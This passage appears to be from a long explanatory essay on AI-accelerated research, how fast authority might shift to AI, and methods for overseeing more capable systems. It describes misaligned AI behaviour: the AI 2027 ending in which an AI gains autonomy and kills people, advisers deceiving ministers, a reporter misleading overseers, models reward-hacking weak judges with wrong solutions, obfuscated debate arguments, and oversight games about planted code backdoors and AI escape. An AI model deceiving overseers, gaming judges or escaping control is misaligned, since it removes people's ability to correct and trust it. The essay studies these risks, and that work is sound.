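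In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

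METR's findings conflict with one of Naam's arguments from September, that there was no sign yet of faster progress. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid acceleration, concedes that the released models alone could support Naam's reading. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking most of the key evidence. METR and Naam agree on autonomy, since METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant.

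A doubled pace would not show that the loop sustains itself. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop strength of 0.5 means that each gain leads to a second gain half as large, a third a quarter as large, and so on. The total is twice the original gain, so the pace eventually doubles and then stays there. Their estimate of a little under 0.6 would slightly more than double the pace. METR's figure is therefore about what a loop still too weak to explode would produce, but it might also appear while the loop is growing stronger.

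*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number like the reproduction number of an infection to describe how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to. If the number is above 1, the process amplifies itself, and this can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1. The paper therefore recommends measuring this feedback loop directly, for example by how much of each improvement carries over into the next model.

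METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he still gives less than even odds that a superintelligence able to automate all AI research will arrive in 2027, because a small change in the rate of acceleration can shift the date substantially.

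## How quickly authority could follow capability

An intelligence explosion would make AI far more capable, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to do what an AI recommended. People's uptake of AI, meaning how fast they come to act on its decisions, can therefore lag behind its capability. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, yet they still carry two pilots who can take over. Uptake can also come before an AI is capable enough, as when Andon Labs put an AI called Luna in charge of a shop's staff although it forgot its own attendance policy.

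Capability depends on chips, experiments and ideas, while uptake depends on contracts, laws, habits and trust. If software doubled in capability every few weeks, as it could with an r well above 1, a city council that met once a month could still take a month to adopt the AI's new bus timetable. But the council could also vote once to let the AI change the timetable without further approval, and later changes would then take effect as soon as the AI made them. Anyone who expects a fast handover therefore has to explain why people would stop approving each change themselves.

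### When human help stops helping

People would have a good reason to step aside if their involvement made the results worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate two effects that are easy to confuse. Let P(H) be how well a person does alone, P(A) how well the AI does alone, and P(H + A) how well they do together. Then

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

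synergy = P(H + A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

The doctor who overruled her AI in one disagreement out of ten got about 971 of 1,000 scans right, compared with 800 by herself and 990 for the AI alone. Augmentation, the gain over the doctor alone, was therefore 171 scans, while synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, was minus 19. A hospital that only compared doctors with and without the AI would see the improvement but not that the AI alone would have got 19 more scans right in every thousand. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which people did better with AI on average, but the combination did no better than whichever of the two was stronger alone.

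They expect synergy to shrink as AI pulls ahead, because a person then has few chances to improve the AI's choice but still has many chances to spoil it. Chess is the best place to test this, since every game has a result and engines (chess programs) have long been stronger than people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine. Freestyle tournaments, held between 2005 and 2008, were open to any mixture of people and programs. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), the mixed teams in those tournaments outperformed both the best humans and the best machines.

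*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same chess players in ordinary tournaments, in tournaments for teams of people and engines, and in tournaments where engines played alone after people had chosen and tuned them. Once engines were involved, results were predicted by skill at working with engines and no longer by skill at playing chess. The two skills were unrelated or even negatively correlated.

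In chess, human help stopped mattering sooner in games that gave players less time to think. The economist Tyler Cowen discussed the approaching end of people's usefulness to engines in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). In a passage quoted in *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013), he wrote that around 2008 the best teams of people and engines beat engines alone in 90-minute games. By 2013 some commentators thought that people added nothing at that speed, though they still did with a day for each move. In games of a minute or less, people had been useless for some time. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best mixed team third. After the results of the engine AlphaZero the following year, Cowen concluded in Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018) that the age of cooperation was over for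 now. He thought people might become useful again if several engines of that strength gave conflicting answers and someone had to question them.

The evidence is less clear for correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, an online discussion, one contributor quotes Jon Edwards, then the world champion, who said that planning was the key and that computers did it badly. In one game he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to advance a pawn one square, a plan he said no computer would have found, but he didn't win that game. Another contributor points out that Edwards won only two games in the final, one because his opponent entered the wrong move and one because his opponent withdrew, and drew the rest. Players on a chess forum counted 126 draws and no wins in the next final, which began in 2022.

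So many draws are hard to interpret. The human players may add nothing, or both sides may play so well that even a real contribution can't produce a win. One participant in the discussion suggests a better test, in which 100 players with engines would each play against the best engines running without human help.

In chess games of an hour or two, people seem to have kept improving on the machine's play for 15 to 20 years after a machine first beat the world champion in a match. If AI improved much faster than chess engines did, that period could be much shorter. Human help would probably stop mattering first in decisions that must be made in seconds, such as how to stop a cyberattack.

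Few decisions have a result as clear as a chess game's. A hospital can check scan readings against biopsies, but a finance ministry never finds out how the budget it rejected would have worked. Without that feedback, officials might keep overruling an AI for years after doing so had stopped improving its decisions, or defer to it while they still had something to add.

Humans can make a useful contribution without being in charge of how it is used. *Modeling the Centaur* also describes simulated teams of Maia, a program that imitates human players, and Leela, a much stronger engine that taught itself. The team had a lot to gain from using Maia's moves at the right moments. But a neural network with no chess expertise learned to choose between the two programs better than a chess expert did.

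Chess players have kept engines out of ordinary tournaments. Even in correspondence chess, the 2023 rules require players to decide their own moves. People play chess because they enjoy it, so they have no reason to stop when an engine plays better. Few patients would want a doctor to keep reading scans for enjoyment if a machine read them better.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Competition could also speed up adoption, especially if everyone expected the winner to take everything. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He thought a fast intelligence explosion made such a lead more likely, because the leader might finish before anyone else had properly started.

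Suppose two countries' AI systems improve at the same rate and one country is six months behind. The leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. If the two governments expected monthly doubling, both would find it hard to justify spending three months checking an AI's plans.

However, a 64-fold lead in research wouldn't make the leader 64 times as powerful. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't take over the world. A rival that is behind could steal the leader's software or deter an attack with weapons it already has. The advantage would also belong to whoever controlled the AI, and that might be a president who made every decision himself. The AI would gain authority of its own only if the president won by following its plans without being able to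 judge them, and then found that he couldn't stop following them.

The leader in AI would need factories as well as software. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, both at the research organisation Forethought, consider whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. They raise this possibility because such regimes might have a structural advantage in expanding industry. Presumably a government that can requisition land and assign workers could also carry out an AI's plans sooner.

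### AI-directed labour

A superintelligence in a data centre can't do physical work itself. It could design robots, but somebody would have to build the factories to make them. People already exist in large numbers and understand instructions, so directing them may be the quickest way for an AI to get physical work done. RentAHuman is a small-scale example.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect industrial growth to begin with AI directing human workers, then move to robot factories that need no people, and finally to machines that build things at the scale of atoms. In the first stage, workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could observe and advise them as they worked. The AI could also reorganize whole factories and keep track of everyone on a complicated project. This stage requires no advance in robotics, so it could begin as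 soon as AI was good enough at thinking.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could multiply physical output by about ten, before robots take over:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
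| More manual workers | About 2 times | People whose office work AI has replaced move to manual jobs |

The three factors multiply to 12, which the researchers round down to ten. They call the work a rough research note and say they aren't very confident in its methods.

The estimate looks high. Some of the best workers are strong or experienced, and an earpiece can't give a novice strength or experience. The best firms are presumably more productive partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the first two factors would count some of the same gain twice. If we take the lower ends of the ranges Davidson and Hadshar cite, 1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms, and leave out the new manual workers, output would rise by a factor of about 2.6. That would still be an enormous gain, and any firm that refused it would struggle against competitors that didn't.

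The estimate also assumes that people would do as the AI advised. Davidson and Hadshar accept that the speed of this stage would depend on regulation and on how well people adapted. They add that higher productivity "might come at the cost of freedom and other things we hold dear". A carpenter with 30 years' experience might resent being told where to put each nail, even if a warehouse worker whose scanner already times her might see little difference.

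How long would an AI need human hands? Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once robots could do all physical work, their number might double in about a year. They get this figure in two ways:

- American manufacturing adds value each year worth about half of its buildings and machines. If all of that went into making more of them, the stock would double in two years, and abundant AI labour might cut this to a year or less.
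- A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it worked day and night as well as a very productive person, it would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. New factories take time to build, though, and allowing for this brings the estimate back to about a year.

By 2025 manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If it took a billion to replace the world's manual workers, the total would have to double just over 13 times, which would take about 13 years at one doubling a year. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time itself to halve after every one to five doublings. If it started at one year and halved after every three doublings, the total would reach a billion in a little under six years.

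On these assumptions, AI would spend several years able to plan nearly everything but build very little. Bales doubted that an AI powerful enough to dominate people would have much use for them. This period would be an exception, since the AI could think far better than people and still depend on them for physical work.

### AI 2027 as a dated forecast

The *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, gives dates for both AI capability and its uptake. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI that programs better than any person. The company uses it to speed up its own research and has superintelligence by about the end of the year. In October, a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using a model that seems misaligned, with a Chinese rival only a few months behind.

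The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee slows down and builds a safer system. In the other, it carries on, officials come to depend on the next model's advice, and the AI gains more and more autonomy. The AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, once robots have made people unnecessary. Adoption is fast in this ending because the company that built the AI is its first user, and because any delay seems to help China.

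In early 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace held from April 2025 onward, superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2029 instead of at the end of 2027, which is a modest delay for such a bold forecast. But the grading mostly covered the growth of capability. The scenario also makes a more unusual claim, that a government would come to rely on an AI within months, and events in 2025 could not test it.

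### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the main case for slow uptake in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay also published in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around many small motors.

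Uptake is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has been through this will want a long trial of the next tool, however good its test scores are.

Law and liability also slow the transfer of authority to AI. American judges have fined lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented, so lawyers have good reason to check an AI's work. Trust can also disappear quickly. In 2023 California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis.

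But liability could eventually favor handing decisions to AI. If an AI became clearly better than doctors at reading scans, a doctor who overruled it and was wrong would be easier to sue than one who had followed it. Insurers might then press hospitals to defer to the AI.

Adoption figures for 2026 offer some support for both fast and slow forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey. In the same month McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that saw any effect on their earnings was unchanged at 37%. This pace looks much more like the gradual spread of electricity than the rapid change described in *AI 2027*.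 But a firm can use AI every day without letting it decide anything, so these figures are only a loose measure of how much authority AI has been given.

Economy-wide averages may also be a poor guide to how quickly authority could follow capability. At Anthropic, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the research within six months. An AI company using its own AI has no outside customer to persuade and already employs people who understand the system. If the intelligence explosion starts inside such companies, slow uptake in hospitals won't delay it much. It could still delay what happens afterwards, unless the resulting AI were able to persuade hospitals to adopt it.

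In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that by "normal" they didn't mean mundane or predictable. That November, they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published a list of points they agreed on. Both groups accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong general AI existed, and that such an AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems in the near future.

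So they disagree more about whether a superintelligence will arrive soon and whether people would let it act than about what it could do. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will mostly choose to keep control, because a system nobody can control is a bad product. Their argument is convincing when the buyer suffers from the product's mistakes, but less so when other people do, or when a buyer who insists on control loses out to a competitor who doesn't.

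### Proposals to slow down

Most proposals for slowing the process aim to limit AI's capability. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

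Legislators have since turned the idea into bills. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence, though few such bills become law. That month in the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the act would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

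A ban on superintelligence needs a definition that an inspector can apply. An essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, argues that intelligence can't be measured objectively, and compares judging it to judging beauty. Bostrom's definition wouldn't help an inspector much, since nobody can test a system in virtually every domain while it is still in training. Lawmakers could instead limit the computing power used for training, but they would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

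The essay also stresses the benefits that a ban might prevent. An AI that could design a deadly virus could perhaps design a vaccine against every such virus, and AI might help with asteroids, climate change or famine. This is a better argument against a general pause than against a ban on superintelligence, because a specialized system might be enough to design vaccines. Even if AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, that doesn't add much to the case against a ban. People might reasonably turn down a technology that would probably help them if it could instead do permanent harm.

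Some people in the industry want to slow AI development without stopping it. Two months after employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. The first proposal is the only one Anthropic committed to carrying out without waiting for others. That fits his argument, since one company can't coordinate by itself, but evaluators slow development only if somebody acts on what they find.

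The American government has declined to make anyone do so. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on superintelligence that provides for internal controls and outside auditors.

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang wrote this after an Anthropic employee claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, with Claude's help, though nobody had yet verified the proof. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable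 than they are in every field. He also criticized the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable.

In the same post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang wrote that AI now lacked "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" rather than intelligence. He meant that AI would soon outperform people in nearly every field. But after electricity arrived, factories took 40 years to sort out problems that were largely about know-how and plumbing, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept Wang's description and still expect a long wait.

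Wang didn't say what the industry should do differently. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang hadn't offered to slow Meta down or to support a government that would. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an international deal with China. People usually object that China would go ahead anyway, but Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, says the Chinese are worried about the same risks. If so, a treaty is possible, but each country would still need a way to inspect the other's data centres.

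Other critics think the warning is about the wrong danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the risk was the people who control the software. She may be right about that risk even if she is wrong about superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would leave existing systems with whoever has them now, including employers and governments that use them to watch people.

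In a separate post, Wang defended Meta's record, citing its months-long delay in launching its Muse model. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. This concrete proposal would probably slow the growth of capability. But it would also lead more people to use more AI, which could speed up the handover that Wang wants to prevent.

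## Judging directions that people cannot check

People who want to keep the final say over an AI need a way to tell its good directions from its bad ones. How hard this is depends on who can check a direction and when they can check it.

People can check some directions immediately. For example, a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. Someone still has to make sure that the proof is of the theorem they had in mind, but they don't have to trust its author.

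Other directions show their results only years later. If an AI tells a government to raise the pension age, the effect on poverty may take 20 years to appear, and two recessions in that time may make it hard to measure. An AI that wrote the budget every year would have written 20 more before anyone could judge the effects of the first.

The people concerned can't check the third kind of direction at all. If an AI tells a customs officer to hold a container until Tuesday, she may never learn what was in it or why Tuesday mattered.

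The second and third kinds matter most when an AI directs people. If people can check a direction at once, the AI's greater ability gives it little power over them, because they can reject any direction that fails the check. Otherwise they have to follow it on trust or refuse it on a hunch, and much of what governments and managers decide cannot be checked at once. People may also trust an AI in one field because of its record in another. A minister might trust its advice on pensions, for example, because it is very good at mathematical proofs.

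### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10% chance that her AI adviser is misaligned. She then watches it make 1,000 good recommendations. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(this record if misaligned) / P(this record if aligned)

If every misaligned adviser would have given the same advice so far, the fraction is 1 and the chance that hers is misaligned is still 10%. If half of all misaligned advisers would have made a revealing mistake by now, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:18, and the chance falls to just over 5%. Her adviser's record shows that it is competent, as the 99% figure did for the doctor's AI, but the record is much weaker evidence of what it will do when it has more to gain.

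A misaligned adviser might wait because the minister would replace it if it acted too soon. But an aligned adviser and a misaligned one can also agree for a long time without deceit. If one aimed to get people into work and the other to raise the published employment figure, they would give the same advice until somebody found an easy way to raise the figure without creating jobs.

The minister could stage a high-stakes case and see what the adviser does. This would catch a careless system, but a very capable one might recognize the test.

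### Eliciting latent knowledge

She could also ask the AI whether its plan will help people. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why the answer may be worthless. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show under each plan, then carries out the plan whose predicted video people would like best. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond but leave the camera showing it in place.

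To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense "know" that somebody will tamper with the camera. To extract this knowledge, its developers add a part called a reporter, which answers questions. They train the reporter on simple cases where people know the right answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

But two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the AI knows. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers. If the training data contains a few human mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces them. When the thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

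The minister has the same problem. If she asks whether a plan created real jobs, a human simulator will output what her statisticians would conclude from the published figures.

More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues accept that independent sensors are worth having, but they don't want to depend on people adding them faster than an AI finds ways around them. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

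*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training an AI only on feedback about its behaviour cannot guarantee that it will be honest, even if the feedback is perfect. Such training might still produce honest systems most of the time, and the theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the AI. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reports that some researchers have found patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true.

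That paper proposes training a model with evaluators who range from poor to excellent, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator in its training. It might learn to tell the truth, or only to satisfy a somewhat more discerning person.

### A hospital that nobody decided to close

So far one person has seen the whole plan, even if she couldn't judge it. An AI that directs many people can give each of them a fragment. Suppose a health authority asks an AI to cut costs, and the AI sends out these instructions over six months:

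| Who | Instruction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments clerk | Send 400 patients a month to the city hospital | Waits are shorter there |
| Personnel officer | Leave three nursing posts empty | The small hospital has fewer patients |
| Purchasing officer | Let the lease on a scanner lapse | Staff are using it less |
| Accountant | Compare the cost per patient at each hospital | The annual review is due |
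| Board | Close the small hospital | It has become too expensive |

Every reason given is true. The small hospital costs £2 million a month to run. It used to treat 1,000 patients a month, at £2,000 each. Now it treats 600, so even if the empty posts and the lapsed lease save £100,000 a month, each patient costs about £3,170. The accountant checks her figures and finds them correct, as does everyone else. But the first instruction produced the facts that justified the later ones, and by the time the proposal reaches the board, the board is mostly confirming what has already happened.

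In the earlier example of an agent that paid strangers to watch a woman's movements, the separate tasks together amounted to a crime. Here nobody has broken the law or lied, and the AI may not be seriously misaligned. It might only have taken its instruction to cut costs too literally. It is not suspicious that each person had only a part of the job, since every large organisation works like that. Usually, though, some manager knows the whole plan and colleagues can ask her about it.

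The board could have caught this if somebody had read all the instructions together. But an AI might issue thousands a day, and AI companies' staff already review very little of what their agents do, so another AI would probably have to do the reading.

### Debate, step by step

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let weaker judges supervise more capable systems, usually with the help of AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest version, in which people talked to an unreliable chatbot before answering difficult questions. People who used the chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people alone. This was encouraging, but the chatbots of 2022 still made many mistakes that people could correct.

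A more ambitious method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It works like this:

1. Two equally capable AIs see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A person reads the exchange and picks the AI that said the most true and useful things.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

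Irving and colleagues illustrate a debate between two AIs with the choice of a holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an express service takes just two weeks. The traveller only has to follow this one line of argument to its end, rather than compare every destination, because each AI has chosen the objection most likely to defeat the other. After training, the AIs can often answer without a debate.

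Debate might well have saved the hospital. A second AI, given access to all the instructions and rewarded for finding fault, could have told the board that the hospital was expensive because the first AI had sent its patients away. The board could have confirmed this by calling the appointments clerk.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a simple algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this algorithm can answer only fairly easy questions. If it can check a proposed answer, it can handle the larger class called NP. If it judges a debate between perfect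 players, it can settle any question in PSPACE, which is everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, says how many primes there are below a trillion. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about 40 rounds, they are disputing a single number, and the judge can easily test whether it is prime.

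### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a judge that never makes a mistake and two AIs that play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, though it grants that it is tempting to conclude from the theorem that a person could supervise AI on any PSPACE problem. The focus on learning seems right, because the theorem shows only that an honest player can win, and developers would still have to train an AI that plays honestly and wins.

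The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter a lot. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that Alice can break a claim into many parts, exactly one of which is false, so that neither she nor Bob can work out which. Bob then knows that something is wrong but can't say where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest AI with realistic computing power can beat a dishonest one with vastly more, but only for a limited class of problems.

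*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a neater answer that covers a wider class of cases. Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is sound because two-thirds of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and that a bare majority would be enough. If the method isn't sound, at most half of the papers are correct and support it, so she has lied about at least one-sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the papers she cites, his chance of picking one she lied about is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. But if she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the paper's new rules, he can point this out, and she loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

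Judging a paper may itself require a debate. If there are three levels and Bob has a one-in-four chance of following Alice's lie at each, he traces it to the bottom one time in 64. About 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If every level has 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

However, an honest Alice also loses if the truth rests on a narrow margin. For example, whether to raise the pension age might depend on one uncertain estimate of how long people will live. Li and colleagues reply that people should distrust any argument that requires many fuzzy judgments to all be right. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the judge without an answer in some of the cases where she most wants one.

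### Experiments with human judges

Human judges make mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew much about. The researchers had about half of the participants start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question.

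Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate corrected some mistakes, but guessing between the two possible answers would have been right 50% of the time, and a government that was right 57.6% of the time about questions like these would still have a serious problem. Pooling several people's judgments in a weighted vote did better, at 65.3%.

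A debater can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

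That is about as large as the judges' lead over guessing in the previous experiment, though the questions were different. Liu and colleagues used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But training would also select for whatever sways judges. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, provided the tricks work as well for true answers as for false ones.

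### Experiments with AI judges

Most debates in training would need an AI judge because people's time is expensive. When Carro and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, and in those it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better, and the judge took the critic's word and checked the solution much less. Five pairings is a small sample, but the judge's behaviour resembles automation bias in people. Further rounds of argument added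 almost nothing, so one good critique may provide most of the benefit.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, reports the test closest to the original proposal. The researchers used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, but adding one kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model with an answer key. The gain from debate is small, but without debate accuracy also fell after its peak, and developers who lack an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

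The critic had a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably go wrong like this unless developers restrict the players. The researchers could see the problem because they knew the right answers, but nobody would know the right answer for a pension policy.

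### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the overseen system pulls ahead. They rated models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games for every one it loses. Models then played four games in which a guard tried to stop or see through an opponent. From the results, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the guard in general ability:

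| Game | What the guard does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Picks the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

In all four games, success generally falls as the gap widens. In debate it settles at about 50%, which looks far better than the results in the other games only because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time.

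These estimates already allow for help from intermediate systems. A trusted AI can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step must succeed, so five steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. If the deceiver has the advantage even against an overseer of equal ability, extra steps don't help.

The numbers are rough. The models were from early 2025, they deceived because the researchers told them to, and the games were much simpler than running a ministry. A more hopeful finding was that stronger models were better judges of debate but no better at misleading the judge.

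The gap in ability between judge and system isn't harmful in itself. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic had to be better than the judge to be useful, and Kenton and colleagues found that another round of debate could make up for a weaker judge. The gap's effect depends on whether greater ability helps the honest side at least as much as the dishonest one. That may be true in mathematics, where a critic can point to the faulty line. There is much less evidence about policy, where a false argument may contain no line that anyone can show to be false.

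### Reading the system's reasoning

Many AI systems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and people or a monitoring program can read it. Reading it is especially useful when a direction's results are distant, because a bad motive might show up in the reasoning years before the harm occurs. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers signed a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

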